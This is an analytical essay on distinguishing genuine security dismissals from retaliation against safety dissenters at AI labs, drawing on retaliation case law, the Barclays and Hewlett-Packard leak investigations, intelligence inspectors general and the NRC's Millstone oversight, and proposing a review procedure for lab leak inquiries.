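The U.S. Supreme Court gave a useful way to think about the second step, the employer's side, which is to ask whether the employer would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not made the report. Nobody can observe that employee, so most of the evidence in these cases comes from trying to find someone similar. The legal tests apply only to protected reports, and talking to METR probably isn't one (see "Which disclosures the law protects"). But the comparison makes sense for any kind of dissent, even if a court wouldn't hear the case.

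### When the complaint came with documents

Murray complained by talking to his supervisor, so it is easy to imagine the same employee without the complaint. When an employee reports a problem by handing over confidential documents, the complaint and the breach are the same act. The court then has to decide whether handing over the documents was reasonable.

Kathy Niswander adjusted claims for an insurer and joined a lawsuit accusing it of paying women less than men. Her lawyers asked for relevant documents. She had none about pay, so she sent them claim files, some with policyholders' personal details, to jog her memory about times when she thought her supervisor had retaliated against her. The insurer fired her when it found out. Gilman weighed six factors:

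- how the employee obtained the documents,
- who received them,
- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her complaint,
- why she handed them over,
- how far the employer's privacy policy reached,
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking the policy.

Niswander lost, mainly because she could have written notes instead. Gilman discussed two earlier cases with different outcomes. In one, an employee named O'Day lost after he searched his supervisor's desk on the night he missed a promotion, copied a file marked "personal/sensitive" and showed it to a colleague. In the other, an employee named Kempcke found documents on a computer his employer had issued to him, thought they showed a plan to push out older managers, and gave them to his lawyer. An appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead because he had obtained the documents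 innocently and hadn't misused them.

These were discrimination cases, and courts might weigh the factors differently when the documents concern a danger to the public. But the factors apply fairly well to a lab. A researcher who comes across one misleading test report in her normal work and sends it to her lawyer is in a strong position. Her position would be much weaker if she downloaded her team's whole folder in case it contained something useful.

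Gilman also applied the rule that a reason the employer honestly believes isn't a pretext merely because it turns out to be wrong, as long as the employer made "a reasonably informed and considered decision". So even if Korbak, Wang and Balesni broke no rule, that wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI retaliated.

Even after a real breach, an employer may dismiss the employee for a different reason. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, describes a case in which an employee took documents and her lawyer later used one of them, a colleague's performance review, to question a witness. The court held that the employer could have dismissed her for taking the documents, but had dismissed her because her lawyer used the review. The law protected that use, and she kept a $10 million verdict.

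Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell is the nearest equivalent at an AI company. Mitchell led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's account and said it had detected that thousands of files had been transferred to several outside accounts. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

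Mitchell's purpose counts in her favour, because the law protects reasonable opposition to discrimination. Most of the other factors favour Google if its description of the files is right. She could have taken notes, or had a lawyer demand that Google preserve the messages, without moving colleagues' private data outside the company. But even if Google had good grounds to dismiss her, it might not have dismissed an equally careless manager who had never criticised it.

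### Seven questions to ask about a dismissal

A board member or journalist reviewing a dismissal usually can't question witnesses under oath, but they can still ask most of the questions a court would. A lab can ask itself the same questions before it dismisses anyone, though no single answer is conclusive.

#### How much harm could the disclosure have done?

Almost any lab would dismiss a researcher who sent a competitor the design of an unreleased model, whatever her opinions. A security reason is therefore believable when the disclosure could do serious harm, because the harm is enough to explain the dismissal. If the disclosure could do almost no harm, it is natural to suspect that the company had another motive.

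But companies also dismiss people over small breaches because of what the breach suggests about them. The court treated O'Day's copying mainly as a "serious breach of trust". OpenAI argued similarly in October 2026, saying it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to the Associated Press. That is a reasonable argument about someone who can access model weights, but lost trust is also the easiest reason to invent, because nobody outside the company can check it. Managers may also stop trusting an employee because she criticised them.

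#### Was the rule clear, and did the employee know it?

The best evidence of a security reason is a written rule that names the conduct and predates it, along with some sign that the employee had read the rule. Meta had both when it dismissed about 20 people for leaking in February 2025, so they could not easily claim to have misunderstood. The company said it tells staff when they join, and reminds them periodically, that leaking internal information is against its policies "no matter the intent".

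A company can use even a clear rule to retaliate. If the rule is so broad that nearly everyone breaks it, the company can dismiss almost anyone and truthfully cite a violation. An unclear rule makes a dismissal less fair, but it is only weak evidence of a hidden motive, because unclear rules are often just badly drafted.

#### Did the lab treat others who broke the rule the same way?

This is usually the most informative question, because it comes closest to comparing the employee with an identical one who didn't complain. It is also easy to answer badly. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 200 of whom are known critics, and it dismisses ten people for sending drafts to outsiders. Three of the ten are critics. Critics are then 4% of the staff but 30% of those dismissed, which looks like strong evidence of retaliation.

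Now suppose that 400 employees sent drafts to outsiders, and 120 of them were critics, because safety researchers consult outsiders more. The lab dismissed three of the 120 critics and seven of the other 280, which is 2.5% of each group. A critic who broke the rule was therefore as likely to be dismissed as anyone else who broke it. The right comparison is among rule-breakers rather than among all staff. This comparison can still mislead if the lab searched only the critics' messages, because it would have missed most of the other 280.

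Google let Linwei Ding, the engineer who stole its AI secrets, keep his access until after he resigned, almost three weeks after it had first questioned him about his uploads. It locked Mitchell's account almost at once. Google appears to have acted faster against a critic than against a thief, but two cases can't show a pattern, and the comparison is rough. The cases are almost three years apart, Google knew at the time about only a small part of what Ding had taken, and its systems may have caught Mitchell's transfers sooner.

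Meta's dismissals show that a large AI company sometimes fires many people for leaking when nobody has suggested that safety warnings were the reason. Meta did not say that the 20 people shared a cause, and the leaks at the time included remarks that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made at a staff meeting. It would be useful to know whether Meta is equally strict with executives who brief journalists on background.

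The Pacing the Frontier petition offers some evidence on whether OpenAI punishes dissent in general. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers. Even if all three dismissed researchers were among them, more than 99% of the signers were not part of that dismissal, so signing alone can't have been enough to lose a job. But a company can't easily dismiss 394 people at once, and it wouldn't need to if dismissing a few prominent signers made the rest more careful. As far as anyone has said, the petition also revealed no secrets, so it shows little about how OpenAI treats critics who work with outsiders.

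In autumn 2026, a person CBS News calls an Anthropic whistleblower repeated a warning about AI in testimony. The treatment of a witness who testifies openly is clearer evidence of whether a company retaliates than the treatment of a suspected leaker, because the company already knows who spoke and can't explain a hostile interview as a search for the source. If Anthropic took action against the witness, it would need some other reason. Good treatment would be weaker evidence in the company's favour, because punishing such a visible critic would do the company serious harm. The comparison also depends on whether the witness still worked at Anthropic and whether they disclosed anything confidential.

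#### Did the inquiry begin before or after the complaint?

A complaint can't have caused an inquiry that had already started, but it may have affected how the inquiry ended. An employee who senses trouble may also complain in the hope of gaining legal protection. If the complaint came first, a short gap before the inquiry is suspicious. The gap is weaker evidence when a researcher criticises the company every week, because any inquiry would then closely follow some complaint.

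Barret Zoph's dismissal shows how hard it is to interpret even a gap of two days. Zoph was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mira Murati, told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to a report cited in Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026). Murati announced on a Wednesday night that Zoph and the company had parted ways. An hour later OpenAI announced that it had hired him, according to Drew's *Thinking Machines' Personnel Shake-Up; ServiceNow Is Still Hiring Young Engineers*.

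In a memo to OpenAI's staff, the executive Fidji Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving. The timing makes it look as if Murati fired him because he was about to defect, but it would also fit if she had been tolerating a real problem with a valuable co-founder and had less reason to do so once he was leaving. The timeline comes from Zoph's new employer, which had an interest in playing down the accusation and said it did not share the concerns. Nobody has presented Zoph as a safety dissenter, so the case is not evidence about whether labs punish dissent.

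#### Has the stated reason stayed the same?

An employer that blames a dismissal on a leak in April, on poor performance in June and on restructuring in court has probably invented at least one of those reasons. A reason that becomes more detailed is much less suspicious than one that changes, because an investigation can turn up new facts. But a company can keep its reason consistent by making it too vague to contradict.

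An employer's reason for firing a dissenter is hardest for an outsider to assess when it has no connection to the dissent. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false". To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need the colleague's complaint, its date and the evidence behind it.

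#### Could the accused answer?

An accused employee may have an innocent explanation, so an employer has a strong reason to put the accusation to them unless it has already made up its mind. The rule about honest mistakes also gives labs a practical reason to ask, since a decision is hardly "reasonably informed" if the company never heard the employee's side.

Early in an investigation, a company can have a fair reason to delay interviewing the employee. A spy who learns about the evidence can destroy the rest of it, and Ding used his interview to lie. But these risks don't usually justify skipping the interview before dismissal, because by then the company can have copied the logs and locked the laptop. Holding an interview also doesn't prove much by itself. An employee who is asked "Did you ever talk to outsiders about our work?" has far less chance to defend himself than one who is shown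 a specific message with a date.

#### Was a lighter penalty available?

Short of firing someone, a lab can give a warning, remove their access to a project, or require approval for outside contacts. If one of these would have dealt with the security risk and the lab never considered it, the lab may have wanted the person gone. This is weak evidence of retaliation in cases of deliberate theft, where a warning would be absurd, and fairly weak evidence when the job can't be done without access to secrets.

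Earlier warnings make it harder to tell a security reason from retaliation. Employers reasonably punish a second offence more heavily than a first. But if the earlier warning was a punishment for raising a concern, a heavier penalty based on it continues the retaliation, even though the later decision would otherwise look routine.

### The questions applied to OpenAI

Too little is public about Pavel Izmailov's dismissal in April 2024 to usefully answer any of the seven questions. For the other four people, the answers depend heavily on their own accounts of what OpenAI told them.

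| Question | Aschenbrenner, April 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Small, if he describes the document accurately | Possibly large if a model design reached outsiders; probably small for incident details given to METR |
| Clear rule | Disputed; the policy of the time is not public | Disputed; the rules and their dates are not public |
| Others treated alike | He says colleagues shared similar drafts; no records | No records |
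| Timing | Inquiry came months after his memo to the board | Inquiry reportedly followed a news article, though the three had long argued for openness |
| Same reason throughout | OpenAI's public reason is brief; he says it gave him several more | Consistent in public, but very broad |
| Chance to answer | OpenAI questioned him; unclear whether he saw the full case | OpenAI questioned them; they say it never raised one rumoured accusation |
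| Lighter penalty | A warning, by his account, if he had not already had one | No public sign that OpenAI considered one |

#### Aschenbrenner

OpenAI can argue that he sent an internal document to outsiders after deciding on his own what was safe to include, which many companies would treat as a serious breach. The months between the memo and the dismissal also support the company's case. If its leaders had wanted to fire him over the memo, they could have done so immediately, but by his account they gave him a warning.

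His best evidence is the remark he attributes to OpenAI, that the memo was why "this is a firing and not a warning", and few employees ever have evidence this good. If the memo had been a protected report, as a similar one might be today, the remark would be direct evidence that the report contributed to his firing, so he'd clear the first step in *Lawson*. It would also badly damage OpenAI's defence on the second step, because it implies that he would have kept his job without the memo.

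But he is the only source for this account. Even if it is accurate, it describes mixed motives rather than a pretext, since he accepts that the company also objected to the document he shared. Mixed motives seem the most plausible explanation, though not by a wide margin. The written recommendation to dismiss him would come closest to settling the question. If it lists the earlier warning as a reason for the heavier penalty, he is right on the main point. If it treats the shared document as sufficient grounds by itself and predates his public complaint, OpenAI's denial becomes much more credible.

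#### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI has a stronger case for opening the investigation than for dismissing the employees. According to Free Press Journal, an article about Astra set off the investigation. That is enough to explain why the company questioned the employees, whatever it thought of their views. Their open letter can't have caused the dismissals, because they published it a week after they were dismissed.

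OpenAI's explanation has also been consistent. The reason it gave on 1 October, which appears in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), was nearly the same as the one it gave on 9 October, when it added that the policies were "clear". This consistency deserves only a little weight because "mishandling sensitive information" could describe both selling a design to a rival and clicking on the wrong email. The company could have kept using the phrase whatever it had found.

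The researchers' best argument is that the reasons for their dismissals don't match the original suspicion. OpenAI reportedly suspected all three of passing on model designs. By their accounts, it then dismissed Korbak over how he communicated with METR, Balesni over contacts with safety organisations, and Wang over access to an email. It is very unlikely that three people known for the same cause each independently committed a different serious offence.

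The coincidence would be much less remarkable if many employees commit offences like these and OpenAI searched only a few people thoroughly. If a close search would find some breach by 30% of staff, the chance of finding one for each of three innocent suspects would be about 3%. If the figure is 80%, the chance is about half. OpenAI can therefore explain the coincidence by saying that such breaches are common, but the more common they are, the harder it is to explain why these three people lost their jobs over them. OpenAI would have to show that the breaches were unusually serious, or that it has dismissed other people for the same thing.

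This is why the recommendation to dismiss them would probably be less decisive than in Aschenbrenner's case. It might show which rule each of them broke and whether anyone proposed a lighter penalty. But if it didn't mention their views on monitorability, that would prove little, because a manager who wanted to punish dissent would have good reason not to put that motive in writing. The most useful missing document would be an anonymised list of everyone OpenAI caught breaking the same rules over the previous two years, with each person's breach and penalty. If colleagues who never criticised the company lost their jobs for similar breaches, the security explanation would be hard to dispute. If those colleagues only got reminders, OpenAI would have to explain what was different about these three.

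## Who should run a leak investigation and who should check it

The records needed to settle the OpenAI cases are in the company's files, and the executives who control those files have already defended the dismissals. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the labs currently control what outsiders hear about safety incidents. The labs also largely control what outsiders hear about their leak investigations. Koch, Turner and Scorah, who campaign for whistleblowers, complained that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but fails to police its own conduct.

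### The argument for independence

People who want someone outside management to check leak investigations usually argue roughly as follows:

1. Employees' concerns are often about the people who run the company.
2. Those people can use investigators who report to them against critics.
3. So someone who doesn't report to them should authorise or review any inquiry into an employee who has raised a concern.

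It is fairly safe to say that employees' complaints often concern the conduct of senior people at the lab. Senior people decide when to release a model, how long to test it and how much to spend on security, so a complaint about any of these decisions is partly a complaint about them. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but the argument depends only on its being common.

The claim about investigators is more contentious, since a professional security team may well refuse an improper order. But the order may not look improper. A chief executive who sincerely believes that a complaint is a smear will see the search for its author as protecting the company, and may describe it to the security team that way.

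Even if both claims are true, the conclusion applies only to inquiries into people who have raised concerns, so it gives no reason to take the whole security team away from the chief executive. Google, for example, could still have investigated Linwei Ding in the ordinary way. The argument also supports adding a check on the existing investigators rather than appointing new ones.

### Barclays and the anonymous letter

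Jes Staley became chief executive of the British bank Barclays in December 2015. In June 2016, a director received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. The letter made personal allegations about someone Barclays had recently hired, criticised the hiring process, and questioned how Staley had dealt with those matters at a previous employer. Three days later, the bank's New York office received a similar letter from people who said they worked for Barclays.

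According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Staley thought malicious outsiders were trying to stop him hiring senior people from competitors. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter. The next day senior colleagues, including some from compliance, advised him not to, because the letters might count as whistleblowing. He accepted this, and the search stopped.

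On 8 July Compliance told Staley that the allegations about hiring looked unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the letter's author in these circumstances. Staley wrongly took this to mean that the letter was no longer a whistleblowing case. Three days later he told the security department that he had clearance to resume the search. Its staff had the envelope sent to a colleague in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where the author had bought the postage, and what it cost. The department tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and the search ended in early August without identifying the author.

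Barclays already had a sensible rule that staff could try to unmask an anonymous whistleblower only if the allegations were both false and malicious, and in practice Compliance made that decision. The rule failed because the security department took the chief executive's word that he had clearance. Checking with Compliance would have stopped the search. The board learned about the search only in early 2017, and then investigated it and reported it to the regulators.

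The FCA fined Staley £321,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, fined him another £321,230, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018). After a 30% discount for settling early, the two fines together were about 14% of his annual income as the FCA calculated it. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job, which some commentators criticised, according to MinterEllison's *First case brought by the FCA and PRA under the SM&CR*. The Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to report to both regulators on how it handled whistleblowing cases.

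This case supports the independence argument well. The letter concerned Staley's own conduct, and the security department did what he asked. It also shows that an honest misunderstanding by a man with a stake in the outcome can cause the problem. Compliance did stop him once, when it knew what he was doing.

### Hewlett-Packard and the boardroom leaker

Hewlett-Packard is a less clear-cut example. In 2006 its chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, wanted to know which director was leaking company information to journalists. CRN's *Hewlett-Packard Under Inquiry In Media Leak Scandal*, which draws on the company's filing, reports that she hired investigators who used "pretexting", fraudulently gaining access to the records of directors' home and mobile phones. They also obtained journalists' phone records. The inquiry pointed to a director named George Keyworth. When Dunn told the board in May, another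 director, Tom Perkins, resigned.

The company's lawyers did not prevent any of this. Out-Law News' *HP investigation went further than previously thought, say leaks* reports leaked details suggesting that two of the company's legal staff had overseen the inquiry with Dunn. In her prepared testimony to Congress, summarised in InternetNews' *Dunn Distances Herself from HP Probe Tactics*, Dunn said she first heard of pretexting in June, after the investigation had ended, from an email exchange between Perkins and the company's outside lawyer. Either the person in charge did not know during the investigation how her investigators were getting private phone records, or she knew and nobody stopped her. A written request listing the methods would have helped in either case.

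Dunn, two other directors and at least three senior executives lost their positions over the scandal, Gordon's *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (2006) reported. Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle civil claims by California and agreed to change its corporate governance, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in ‘pretexting’ scandal* (2006). The following year it settled, without a fine, a Securities and Exchange Commission charge that it had concealed why Perkins resigned. The SEC held that Perkins had disagreed with the board over showing the board the investigation's findings and asking the suspected leaker to leave, and that investors were entitled to know this, according to Fortune's *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe* (2007).

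This case supports having someone check a leak investigation, because people who badly want to find a leaker stop questioning their own methods. It also complicates the usual proposal to let the board supervise, because the person who started this inquiry chaired the board. The case doesn't show that leaders use leak inquiries against critics, since nothing in these accounts suggests that Dunn was punishing Keyworth for raising a concern about her.

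### The case against an independent office

A lab might react to Barclays by creating a security office that answers to no executive. This could be worse than leaving the chief executive in charge, because the board can at least remove a chief executive. The office could read everyone's messages, including the chief executive's, and open an inquiry into anyone. Its head would know which director was having an affair and which one was talking to a rival about a job. An executive who tried to restrain the office would seem to have something to hide.

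Most supporters of independence can accept this objection, because their argument doesn't require such an office. The security team can keep its tools and its place under the chief executive, while a separate reviewer has only the power to refuse a search, much as a judge decides whether to sign a search warrant but doesn't search the house. With only that power, the reviewer can't pursue a vendetta.

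The opponents reasonably answer that a reviewer who reads only what the investigators write will approve nearly everything, because the investigators know the case and choose what to include. The best remedy is probably to compare the search logs from a sample of finished cases with what the investigators had asked to do. Whoever does this needs some access to sensitive records, but much less than the investigators already have.

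Delay is also a risk, because a spy who learns that the lab suspects him can copy files within the hour. But the lab can suspend a suspect's access immediately and wait for approval before reading his private messages. An innocent suspect loses a day or two of work.

Outside reviewers also increase the number of people who know the secret, but they usually don't need to know much of it. They can decide whether an inquiry is justified if they know that a design leaked, how sensitive it was and who had seen it, without learning how it works. Labs have begun to let outsiders see far more than this. Nolan reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic said in September it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices.

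The objection is stronger when the dispute is about whether something was secret at all, as with Aschenbrenner's document, because then the reviewer has to read it. Even so, letting one reviewer read one document on the company's premises seems a small risk when the lab's own employees already share that document.

### Inspectors general

For decades, US federal agencies have had inspectors general, internal watchdogs who investigate waste, fraud and retaliation. Those in the intelligence agencies are the closest match for a lab, because employees there handle secrets and a manager can end someone's career by taking away their access.

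President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), forbids managers in these agencies to punish an employee for a protected report, including by removing their security clearance. An employee who thinks they were punished for such a report can ask the agency's inspector general to review the case, and an inspector general who finds retaliation can recommend giving the job or clearance back. An employee who loses can request a panel of three inspectors general, none from the agency that did the first review. The panel has 180 days to finish, and the agency head then has 90 days to report what they did about its recommendation.

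The directive has two weaknesses. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who chairs the panel, also decides whether to convene it. And the panel can only make recommendations, so the agency still makes the final decision about its own conduct. In *Where We Stand on President Obama’s “Policy Directive” on National Security Whistleblowers*, Orr complains that agencies have sole authority over such cases, without external review. That overstates the problem, since the panel exists, but Orr is right about who makes the final decision.

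The early results were poor. Seenthis' *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, which reposts a Daily Beast article, describes an inspection that officials halted shortly before it was finished. The inspectors had examined 190 alleged reprisals in six agencies and found one decision in the employee's favour, which took 742 days. The NRO, which runs US spy satellites, has released a file quoting the inspectors' view that employees had "minimal chance" of having a complaint upheld. Many of the complaints may have been weak, but if even 5% had merit, employees should have won nine or ten.

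The panels did eventually start to work. Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases* reported the first public sign, an instruction to the two agencies to reexamine two employees' claims. Congress has since put the panels into law, but they are still slow. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office received five new requests for a panel between October 2025 and March 2026, closed three, and was still considering 28. At that rate, it would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even with no new requests. In the same months, the office also finished six investigations of alleged reprisal, upholding part of one complaint and rejecting the other five.

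Ordinary investigations take a long time too. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a study of six intelligence inspectors general by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that completed cases took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office, and that open cases had been running for an average of 589 days. Three of the offices did not consistently document that they had updated people who alleged reprisals on their cases. After a wait that long, a dismissed AI researcher would probably have another job, and the lab would probably have released several new models.

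Inspectors general also depend on whoever has the power to fire them. On the fifth day of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", the same accusation that people worried about an uncontrolled investigator would make. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes agreed he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. A lab that wants an independent reviewer therefore has to decide who can remove that person and what happens if someone does so improperly. Requiring the lab to pay out the rest of the reviewer's contract would at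 least make improper removal expensive.

### The nuclear regulator and Millstone

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and forbids their owners to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. Its rule is broader than most laws that cover AI labs. Under NRC guidance, "an internal or external expression of safety concerns" may be a protected activity, so an employee does not always have to go to the right official first.

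NRC employees who disagree with an agency decision can also file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel that had no part in the decision, normally including someone the employee suggested, examines the technical question and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal. The procedure puts the disagreement on record and gets it a written answer, but doesn't require managers to change the decision. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that the reactors should shut down until their owner had properly assessed newly studied earthquake risks. The agency rejected his argument in 2014.

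#### What went wrong at Millstone

The best-documented attempt to repair a company that punished its critics took place at Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut whose three reactors were all shut by the end of March 1996. The owner's own reviewers had been reporting since 1991 that managers failed to fix known problems and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. Staff were taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a sign that they had little faith in the company's channels. A State of Connecticut advisory council criticised both the owner and the NRC for failing to respond to employees promptly and appropriately.

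In October 1996 the NRC ordered the owner to hire an outside overseer before it could restart any of the reactors. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) has several features that a lab could copy:

- The NRC had to approve the overseer, and none of its members could have worked on the activities they would be checking.
- The overseer could go anywhere on the site and investigate alleged harassment itself.
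- It had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every three months, so managers could not edit them first.
- The company had to answer every recommendation.
- If an employee refused to take a concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseer had to pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name.
- The oversight would last until the NRC was satisfied, with no fixed end date.

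The NRC approved a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. The owner also increased the staff who handled employees' concerns from three or four people to about 25, and set up an Executive Review Board. The board examined every proposed written reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or dismissal, including those of contractors, to make sure that it wasn't retaliation (Callan, 1998, *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*).

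#### How well it worked

By early 1999 the NRC's staff thought the plant had changed. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) reported that an overwhelming majority of employees were now willing to raise concerns, that most who had used the company's programme would use it again, and that far fewer people were taking allegations to the NRC. One reactor had restarted in July 1998. A case of possible retaliation arose in the summer of 1997 despite the controls, but the company and Little Harbor both investigated it thoroughly. Travers still saw "some fragility" in the new arrangements. The Commission lifted the order in 1999, on condition that Little Harbor stay on as a consultant.

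This evidence is encouraging but limited. The NRC was judging the success of its own order and relied heavily on the overseer it had approved. The company had also replaced important managers, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the oversight. Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the owner's plants for 12 months after the order ended, so that it wouldn't write flattering reports in the hope of more business. The company asked to drop this term as the order was ending, and the NRC's staff didn't object. The staff had good reason to trust Little Harbor, but their decision slightly weakens the safeguard because the next overseer may expect the same favour.

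In 2021 an executive at Millstone's later owner said that the plant still had a programme for employees' concerns, as every nuclear plant does, and that staff could go directly to the NRC (quoted in The Day, *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). That shows the channels survived, but the only evidence that people feel safe using them is the company's word.

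The oversight at Millstone seems to have worked much better than Directive 19, most likely because the regulator had more leverage. An intelligence agency loses very little by ignoring a panel's recommendation, but Millstone's owner could not sell electricity from the reactors until the NRC was satisfied. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner, and the NRC's record $2.1 million fine was small by comparison. Nobody has comparable power over how an AI lab treats its staff. A lab that copied only Millstone's independent consultants would lack that outside leverage, which was the more important part of the oversight.

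### A procedure for a lab

A lab could combine the useful parts of these models in seven steps.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | Choosing a suspect first and looking for an offence afterwards | Some work, and a document that a court may later read |
| Approval by a second body | A leader using security staff against a critic, as at Barclays | Up to a day's delay; a few more people know about the case |
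| Limits on searches | Unlawful methods, as at Hewlett-Packard, and searching until something turns up | Investigators may miss a second breach |
| Separate handling of the concern | Losing a true warning because its author is in trouble | Two teams examine some of the same facts |
| Notice and reply | Dismissing someone who has an innocent explanation | A guilty person can prepare a story |
| Outside review | The company judging its own dismissal | Money, time and another outsider with access |
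| Published counts | A pattern of punishing critics that nobody can see | Small numbers may identify people |

Suppose a newspaper prints the design of a lab's unreleased model. Forty people had access to the design, including a safety researcher who complained to the board last month and often talks to outsiders.

Before anyone reads her messages, the lead investigator writes down what leaked, which rule she may have broken, and why the evidence points to her more than to the other 39. It would be enough that she is one of two people who opened the draft the newspaper quoted. Her job involves criticising the company and having many outside contacts, so those aren't good enough reasons. In OpenAI's case, the investigators would have had to say which conversations with people at Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt worked, went beyond what the company had allowed. Contact with someone there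 would not have been suspicious in itself, because OpenAI had given Redwood access after the Hugging Face break-in.

The request then goes to the second body, which might be an independent director and an outside lawyer. If only inquiries into people who have raised concerns need approval, the security team will learn who has complained in confidence. It is safer to send the reviewers every case with a named suspect and let them check the name against a list of those people that the security team can't see. This shouldn't overwhelm the reviewers. The monitoring system in the earlier hypothetical lab of 5,000 people flagged about 72, and if that were a year's total, they would have one or two cases a week. They would look much harder at the few that involved critics.

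The reviewers must give their answer directly to the security team, because at Barclays the answer went through the person who wanted the search. In an emergency, the team could suspend accounts and preserve records immediately, then get the reviewers' decision within 24 hours. Some employees might raise a concern just to get this protection, but it won't help a thief much, because a reviewer who sees decent evidence will approve the search.

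The approval should name the accounts, dates, contacts and methods it covers, and bind any private investigators the lab hires. Unrelated breaches found along the way are harder to handle. OpenAI reportedly suspected Jasmine Wang of passing on model designs and then, by her account, dismissed her over an executive's email. A reasonable rule would require investigators to ask for a new approval if they find something serious, such as copied model weights, and to pass minor breaches to the employee's manager, who would treat them like anyone else's. This would let some small offences go, which seems acceptable because a thorough search of almost anybody might find many.

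Meanwhile, someone who has no part in the leak investigation should look into what the researcher told the board. She may have leaked the design and also be right that the model is dangerous. A company can do this without knowing who complained, as Barclays did when its compliance staff investigated the letters, found the allegations unsubstantiated and closed the cases.

If the evidence still points to the employee, the lab gives her a written accusation with the messages and dates it relies on. She gets a week to reply, help from a lawyer, and supervised access to the emails she needs for her defence. Mikita Balesni presumably lacks such access. The lab will usually have suspended her access to secrets by this stage, so a week's delay adds little risk. Someone other than the investigator should decide the outcome and record which lighter penalties they considered. A board like Millstone's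 could check the decision before it takes effect.

A dismissed employee should be able to ask for an outside review, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. The reviewer would report to the board and the executives at the same time, and the company would have to answer each finding in writing. If the reviewer can only make recommendations, the lab may ignore an inconvenient report. But few labs would let an outsider order them to restore someone's access to model weights. A workable compromise is to let the reviewer award money, such as lost pay and unvested equity, and let the lab decide whether to rehire the person. The lab would then have to pay for retaliation, but would never have to share its secrets with someone it distrusts.

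Finally, the lab should publish yearly counts of inquiries, of the people investigated who had raised concerns, and of the penalties given to those people and to the others investigated. It should also publish how often the second body refused a request. If the reviewers approved all of the last 100 requests, either the investigators are very careful or the reviewers aren't scrutinizing the requests, and outsiders would know to ask which. The intelligence inspectors general publish similar figures about far more secret work. A lab with few cases could combine several years of figures.

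### What boards and safety committees can do now

A lab's board could adopt most of this procedure without waiting for a new law. The easiest step is to tell the security team in writing that no executive's word counts as clearance to identify or investigate someone who has raised a concern. That instruction would have stopped the second search at Barclays.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees security practices, which plausibly include leak investigations. The committee could ask to see the grounds for the October dismissals and how OpenAI has treated other people who broke the same rules. It could also ask the security team to get the committee's approval in future cases. Its known powers cover models, not staff, so the chief executive, Sam Altman, might object, but the full board could settle the matter with a vote. Altman sits on the board and would need to recuse himself.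 OpenAI has not publicly said whether the committee or the board has reviewed the dismissals.

Anthropic's board could do this more easily in one respect, because directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust form a majority. It could appoint one of them to review any inquiry into an employee who has raised a concern. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so a board committee would be a weaker check and an outside reviewer would matter more.

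Labs' contracts with outside assessors, including any hired under the White House accord, could also require the lab to tell the assessor when it investigates an employee over contact with that assessor, and let the assessor say which messages it had asked for. METR could then have given evidence about Korbak's communications before OpenAI dismissed him. The assessor shouldn't decide the case, though, because assessors rely on employees who speak frankly and would have an interest in protecting them.
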